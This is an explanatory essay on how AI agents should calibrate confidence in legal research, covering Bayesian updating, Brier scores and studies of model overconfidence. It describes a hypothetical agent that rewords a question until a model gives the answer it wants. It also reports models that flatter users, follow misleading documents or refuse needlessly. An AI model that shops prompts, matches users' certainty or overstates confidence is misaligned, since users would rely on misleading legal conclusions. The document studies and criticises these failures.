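When research has found no controlling decision, a text's ordinary meaning is still evidence of the correct reading, and the correct reading is evidence of what a court will decide. But each step adds doubt, so an agent should at least ask the three questions separately. It should include any persuasive decisions and related documents when it asks about the correct reading and about what a court will decide.

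### Prompt shopping

Prompt shopping means rewording a question until the model gives the answer the user wants. Newsom expected some lawyers to try it, but noted that they can already shop for favourable dictionary definitions. He thought models were probably less open to manipulation than dictionaries, as long as users disclosed how they had done their research. The experiments on rewording weaken that comparison, since a lawyer can phrase a question in far more ways than there are dictionaries to choose from.

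An agent can steer a model toward the answer it wants without intending to cheat. Suppose a landscaper's AI agent wants to accept a trampoline job and needs to know whether his insurance would cover it. It asks a model whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, and the model answers that it probably isn't. The agent asks again, adding the retaining wall and new turf it forgot to mention the first time, and the model answers "possibly". The agent then asks whether the model agrees that landscaping includes practical changes to a yard, and whether this job would therefore qualify. The model says yes, and the agent accepts the job.

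Each change looks like a reasonable clarification. The agent introduced bias by looking for something missing from its question after each unwelcome answer and stopping once it got a welcome one. The last question also invited agreement, and Purushothama and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such prompts can influence a model's answers.

Suppose a model answers "covered" to 70% of phrasings when the job is covered, and to 30% when it is not. If the agent asks once, a "covered" answer is more than twice as likely when the job is covered as when it is not. If the agent instead asks up to five times, rephrasing the question until it gets that answer, and the answers are independent, it will succeed 99.8% of the time when the job is covered and 83% of the time when it is not. The final answer looks the same as before, but it is now almost worthless as evidence. Real answers from one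 model would not be fully independent, so the agent would succeed less often in both cases, but the bias would remain.

Choosing the phrasings in advance would prevent most of this. The agent could write several versions of the question before seeing any answers, including one about whether the job is *not* covered, and count all of the results. If it learns a new fact partway through, it can add the fact to every version and start again. It should also keep unfavorable answers. Newsom published every answer to the question he repeated in *Deleon*, and an agent can do this more easily than a judge because software can log each query automatically. A person reviewing the decision could then see that the "yes" came on the third attempt.

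## How much a research result should change an agent's confidence

When an agent finishes its research, it has to decide how far to trust the answer. To do that, it needs to estimate the probability that the court with jurisdiction would find the act lawful, after any appeal, if someone brought the question there. This estimate excludes uncertainty about whether the law would be enforced. It also works for open questions, because one forecast of a court's decision can be better than another even when no authority settles the point.

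### One result and a second run

Bayes' rule shows how far a result of "lawful" should change an agent's confidence that an act is lawful. The change depends on how often the research would return "lawful" for lawful acts compared with unlawful ones.

The shopping agent's question is whether its maker "accesses" a site that only the user's browser contacts, in a state where no controlling court has ruled. Assume that the agent starts out 50% confident that the act is lawful, and that its research returns "lawful" for 80% of acts a court would find lawful and 30% of acts it would find unlawful. Out of 200 such questions, half of them about lawful acts, the research would return "lawful" 80 times correctly and 30 times wrongly. One "lawful" result should therefore raise the agent's confidence to 80/110, or about 73%.

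An "unlawful" result would have lowered the agent's confidence to 22%. The final figure also depends on where the agent started. If it had started at 20%, the same "lawful" result would have raised its confidence only to 40%.

Now the agent runs the same model again and gets "lawful" again. If the two runs err independently, both return "lawful" for 64% of lawful acts and 9% of unlawful ones, and the probability that the act is lawful rises to 88%. If the second run makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 73%. An agent that assumes independence when the errors are identical is therefore 15 points too confident. After ten "lawful" results it would be 99.99% sure, though the probability would still be 73%.

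Real errors fall somewhere between independent and identical, and errors from repeated runs of one model are probably closer to identical. The 2023 models that Dahl and colleagues tested often repeated their mistakes when asked again.

Two models can also fail on the same questions. In Legal Research Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both failed about 197 of the 413 questions, going by the paired results that Drozdov and colleagues published. If their failures were unrelated, both would have failed about 142. This overlap is a reason not to treat the models as independent. It doesn't show how often they would agree on a false conclusion, because some questions are hard for every model, and two models that fail the same question may give different wrong answers.

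### Masked doubt and the Brier score

The Brier score measures how accurate a set of stated probabilities was. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a perfect score is zero. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

Suppose an agent answers "lawful" to 100 questions, states 90% confidence every time, and is right on 60. Each right answer has a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one has a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.33. If the agent had stated 60% throughout, the average would have fallen to 0.24 because its confidence would have matched its accuracy, even though it knew no more law.

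The score has three parts: calibration error, minus resolution, plus inherent uncertainty.

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that proved right. Here it is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09.
- Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort the questions into groups with different outcomes. It is zero here because the agent says the same thing about every act.
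- Inherent uncertainty depends only on the mix of outcomes. With 60 lawful acts and 40 unlawful ones it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The name is a little misleading for law, since good research can remove the part that comes from resolvable doubt.

Masked doubt is overconfidence, as when an agent states 90% confidence but knows no more than an agent that accurately states 60%.

If both now do research with the error rates assumed earlier, the research returns "lawful" for 48 of the 60 lawful acts and 12 of the 40 unlawful ones. A "lawful" result is right 80% of the time, and an act with an "unlawful" result still has a 30% chance of being lawful.

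| What the agent does | Stated chance that the act is lawful | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research, overconfident | 90% for every act | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| No research, honest | 60% for every act | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Research, honest | 80% or 30%, depending on the result | 0 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Research, taken as certain | 100% or 0%, depending on the result | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

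The agent in the last row did useful research but lost the benefit by treating each result as certain. It scores the same as an agent that did no research and reported 60% confidence.

Research improves the score by increasing resolution, which means helping the agent separate lawful from unlawful acts better than it could before. If the research returned "lawful" equally often for both, resolution would stay at zero, however many cases it cited. An agent that was already well calibrated would then either keep the same confidence or become overconfident.

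### How confident models are on legal questions

Few studies have measured the confidence AI tools state on legal questions, and those that have suggest that the tools often sound more certain than they should. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer products in early 2026 on 60 scenarios about Indian contract law. Each product had to give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. ChatGPT was wrong while giving a confidence score of at least 9 in 6.7% of the scenarios, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. Meta AI's average confidence score was 9.1.

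Ten of the scenarios concerned specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract. Judges could once choose whether to grant one, but a 2018 amendment normally requires them to. ChatGPT got 70% of these scenarios right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, although all three had scored at least 80% on offer, acceptance and the formation of contracts. It is unsettled whether the amendment covers older contracts, because India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it doesn't, then recalled that ruling in late 2024.

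A careful system should point this out. But the prompt told each product to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which left little room to express doubt outside the score. John and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the scores. Their measure also doesn't count how often the products were confident and right, so it can't show whether answers scored 9 are right 90% of the time.

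*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a larger test with US case law, examined what models do when the right authority is missing. It used 5,314 passages from court opinions, each with the description of a cited case's holding removed. Models had to pick the right holding from five candidates or choose "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding among the candidates with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct.

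Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. GPT-6 Luna did so 67% of the time, and in a small pilot its stated confidence in such picks averaged 91%. These were mostly low-cost models on low reasoning settings, with no search tool, so a strong research agent may do better. But an agent faces the same situation whenever its search misses the controlling case and returns five similar ones.

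Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, selected a holding in 30% of the passages that had no correct option. It selected none in 26% of the passages that did have a correct option, compared with under 8% for every generative model. Its probabilities were off by about 6 points on average, which is good calibration.

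Jev was well calibrated, but only 64% of its answers were right. Demir trained two versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same task, one using Jev's probabilities and the other using the correct answers. Both had a calibration error of 2 to 3 points, but accuracy was 64% for the version trained on Jev's probabilities and 75% for the one trained on the correct answers. The second version had better resolution, a component of the Brier score.

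Results for statutes are similar. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave models questions about statutes without enough material to answer them. It reports that one model correctly recognised that the material was insufficient 54% of the time, and another, HyperClovaX-14B, 43%.

Misleading documents further reduce reliability. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it. They then altered effective dates, exceptions or the rank of a provision in the supplied documents. Although the instructions allowed the models to disregard material that looked wrong, the models had trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones and were overconfident when the documents were false. Larger models were more susceptible, which Molfetta and colleagues link to these models' greater readiness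 to follow instructions.

### Whether searching adds accuracy or only confidence

No legal study reviewed here compares the same model's confidence before and after a search, so the best evidence comes from general knowledge questions. It suggests that search helps models get more questions right but also makes them more confident about the ones they still get wrong.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answering from memory, with a search tool, and with a search tool after extra training in using it. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 34.3% and then to 43.1%. On the questions the model got wrong all three times, its average confidence also rose, from 88% to 90% to 95%. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on maths problems, lowering confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 87% on one test.

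Xuan and colleagues think search results are noisy and seem to support an answer whether or not it is right, while code gives definite feedback. If they are right, looking up a citation is only partly like running code, because the database gives definite feedback on whether the case exists but not on whether it supports the conclusion.

This result comes from one small model, and the effect isn't inevitable. When Xuan and colleagues trained models with rewards for accurate confidence as well as right answers, calibration error fell by up to 68% with little or no loss of accuracy.

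Search may also make models less likely to say that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 general questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

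The models did worst on questions that lacked necessary information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. With search, they recognised the problem only 22% of the time. The question "Is this legal?" has the same problem if the user hasn't said where.

Some results are more favourable to search. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the right level of confidence to scientific claims 48.7% of the time without search and 89.3% with it. Search could help similarly in law if it finds a judge or commentator saying how settled the point is. Xie and colleagues likewise found that models declined to answer more often when the retrieved documents showed that the answer was unknown.

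Stated confidence can still help rank answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) reports that when web research agents claimed 90% to 94% confidence, the best of them was right only 53% of the time. But answers with confidence below 70% were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' confidence works for ranking but is too high to use as a probability until someone corrects it against known results.

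The correction has to match the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study outside law, found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A correction based on questions of textbook law would therefore probably be too weak for a question on which courts are split. Users also cannot assume that the most accurate model is the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) compared 15 leading models on 200 general questions, some of them unknowable, and found that it was not.

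### Research that would have come out the same way

A result is weak evidence if the agent would probably have got it whether or not the act was lawful. This table again uses assumed rates, with a starting probability of 50%.

| Result | Chance of it if the act is lawful | Chance of it if the act is unlawful | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lawful", after a neutral question | 80% | 30% | 73% |
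| "Lawful", after the user said it was allowed | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| A supporting case, after a search only for support | 95% | 85% | 53% |

American courts have decided so many cases that a search for support will usually find something. The supporting case in the last row is real, and the agent may describe it accurately, but finding it raises the probability by only three points. A failed search would change the probability much more, lowering it to 25%. Support found by prompt shopping, which means rewording a question until the tool gives the desired answer, is weak evidence for the same reason.

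A user can bias the research without asking for a particular answer. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated legal consultations, describes models that adopt a client's account as the premise of their analysis and then use real legal knowledge to support it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes "certainty matching", in which a model expresses more or less confidence than the evidence warrants because the user sounds sure or unsure. Neither paper reports how often these problems occur with legal questions. Outside law, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that reasoning models held their position under disagreement better than other models and challenged more false premises.

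An agent working for a user nearly always knows what the user wants. It can reduce the bias by giving the research step only the facts and the place, leaving out the user's opinion and the planned purchase.

People and agents can also mistake a research report's polish for evidence. Among the 13 models in Legal Research Bench, those that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, but Drozdov and colleagues think this reflects the models' general ability. When they read some of the answers, they found that most of the extra length came from headings, background and undisputed points, all of which a wrong answer can also contain.

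John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they checked AI-generated citations. Students who had met several fabricated citations averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale, and those who had met none averaged 2.8. The most likely explanation is that people start checking after a tool gives them false citations, although students who check more would also find more fabrications. Misstated holdings are harder to notice, so they are less likely to prompt checking.

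An agent may also be too confident in its own report when reviewing it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, outside law, models were more confident in an answer they had given than in the same answer from a user. A model's confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when the user had proposed them and as high as 60% when the model had given them itself. An agent could therefore present its draft to the reviewing model as someone else's work, which should make the review stricter but would not remove mistakes that come from what the model has learned about the law.

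### How far lawyers agree

Even perfect calibration wouldn't justify near-certainty on many legal questions, because experts disagree about them. In the grading study for Legal Research Bench, attorneys agreed on 83.4% of 341 rubric items, even though other attorneys had chosen the questions because they had objective answers. Some of that agreement is chance, since graders who pass most items will often give the same grade. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.644, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

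If the 83.4% figure is the rate at which two attorneys agreed with each other, and their errors were independent, each was right about 91% of the time. They were judging whether an answer met a written criterion, which is easier than predicting how a court will rule. Attorneys probably agree less often on open legal questions. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, for example, a trial judge and three appeals judges read the same record and reached opposite results.

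90% is a sensible ceiling for an agent's confidence on an interpretive question unless the agent has a specific reason to go higher, such as a controlling decision on nearly identical facts. A long report with many citations is not enough reason to exceed it.

### What lowers doubt and what only reveals it

An agent can reduce its doubt by searching for the best authority against its conclusion, including later decisions that limit the cases it relies on. Suppose the agent thinks an act is 50% likely to be lawful, and this kind of search finds contrary authority for 60% of unlawful acts and 5% of lawful ones. Finding contrary authority would lower the probability that the act is lawful to 8%, while finding none would raise it to 70%. If the search found contrary authority for only 20% of unlawful acts, finding none would raise the probability to just 54%. No test here measures how much this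 search improves legal answers, but the reasoning is sound and the search takes little effort.

Asking a different model mainly helps identify which answers need checking. Demir accepted the answer of Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a decision model chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, but the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model could block an answer but not supply a better one, so a person still had to do the legal work on the blocked passages.

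If an agent can take only one extra step, checking a new source is usually more useful than having a second model read the same search results. The second model will also miss anything those results left out, but the text of the statute, a citator's list of later decisions or a second case database might include it.

Reporting that courts are split shows an agent that the answer is in doubt, and sometimes lets the agent resolve that doubt. Before *Van Buren*, an accurate report of the disagreement between the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits would have answered the question for anyone who knew they were in one of those circuits. For someone in a circuit that hadn't ruled, it would only have shown that the question was open. Agents can't yet report splits reliably, and they did worse on questions about splits than on any other type in Legal Research Bench.

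Declining to answer doesn't lower doubt, but it stops a guess from passing as a finding. It also has a drawback, as Jev's needless refusals illustrate. A partial refusal can be misleading too. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), models answering questions about Taiwanese law could leave out citations they were unsure of. Three of them then named a specific article only about 5% of the time, but 86% of their answers still appealed to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". Those answers claimed legal authority without giving readers a specific article to check. In a useful refusal, the agent says what it looked for, what it found and which point remains undecided.

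Asking a lawyer can reduce resolvable doubt. Lawyers scored below the AI products overall in the Vals AI comparison, so referral makes the most sense for questions where lawyers did better, such as those with conflicting authorities. A lawyer's mistakes are also less likely to match the agent's. On a truly open question, a lawyer can only give a better forecast, but may know how to avoid the question, for example by getting the site's written permission.

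### When to stop researching

In Legal Research Bench, models that searched more did not give better answers, so an agent needs a better rule than "search until confident". *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) studied agents that answered general knowledge questions and used confidence to decide whether to search again. Even well-calibrated confidence showed only how risky it was to answer now, not whether another search would help. A correction to the confidence scores, fitted before the search, also stopped working as the research went on. After three rounds, the corrected scores were worse than the raw scores for all three models tested.

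Another search is worth running only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the purchase is worth $10 to the user if it is lawful and would cost them $40 if it is not. At an 80% probability that it is lawful, the expected gain and the expected loss are both $8, so the agent should buy only if the probability is higher than that. At 73%, it should not buy.

A second, independent result with the error rates assumed above could change that. It has a 66% chance of coming back "lawful", which would raise the probability to 88% and make acting worth about $3.84 on average. Otherwise, the agent refrains and loses nothing. The extra research is therefore worth up to 0.66 × $3.84, or about $2.55. Rerunning a model that would make the same mistakes is worth nothing. At $0.59 per question, Muse Spark 1.3 Max would be worth running here.

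If the loss were $1,000, the agent would need a probability of 99%. Starting from 50%, it would need five independent "lawful" results in a row to get there, and few legal questions have five independent sources. When the stakes are this high, research alone will rarely be enough unless the agent finds a controlling decision.

The agent shouldn't choose these values by itself. Demir varied how much worse a wrong citation was than an unnecessary review. When it was ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person. He argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should decide how much risk to accept, not the company selling it. An agent's user should make that decision too, and some losses, such as a criminal charge or harm to someone else, shouldn't be weighed against saving $10.

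Before each new search, the agent should be able to name a result that would change its decision. It should continue if a specific gap remains, such as an unread later decision or an unchecked amendment, and filling it is likely to be worth the effort. If the agent has read the statute, the controlling court's decisions and the best opposing authority, and they leave the point undecided, more searching will mostly raise its confidence without resolving the point. It should then refrain from acting if the probability is too low for the stakes. It should ask if a person can supply something that research can't, such as the user's location, a fact about the software, permission from the site or a decision about risk.

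When the shopping agent should stop researching depends on the place and the date. In California in late August 2026, the Ninth Circuit's opinion favoured the agent's maker, but Amazon's request for a rehearing was pending. The court refused that request on 10 September, and waiting for the decision would have been more informative than searching further. In New York, the agent can stop once it has found the same opinion and confirmed that no controlling court has followed or rejected it. If too much doubt remains, the agent can fill the basket and leave the user to log in and pay, or ask the site for permission.
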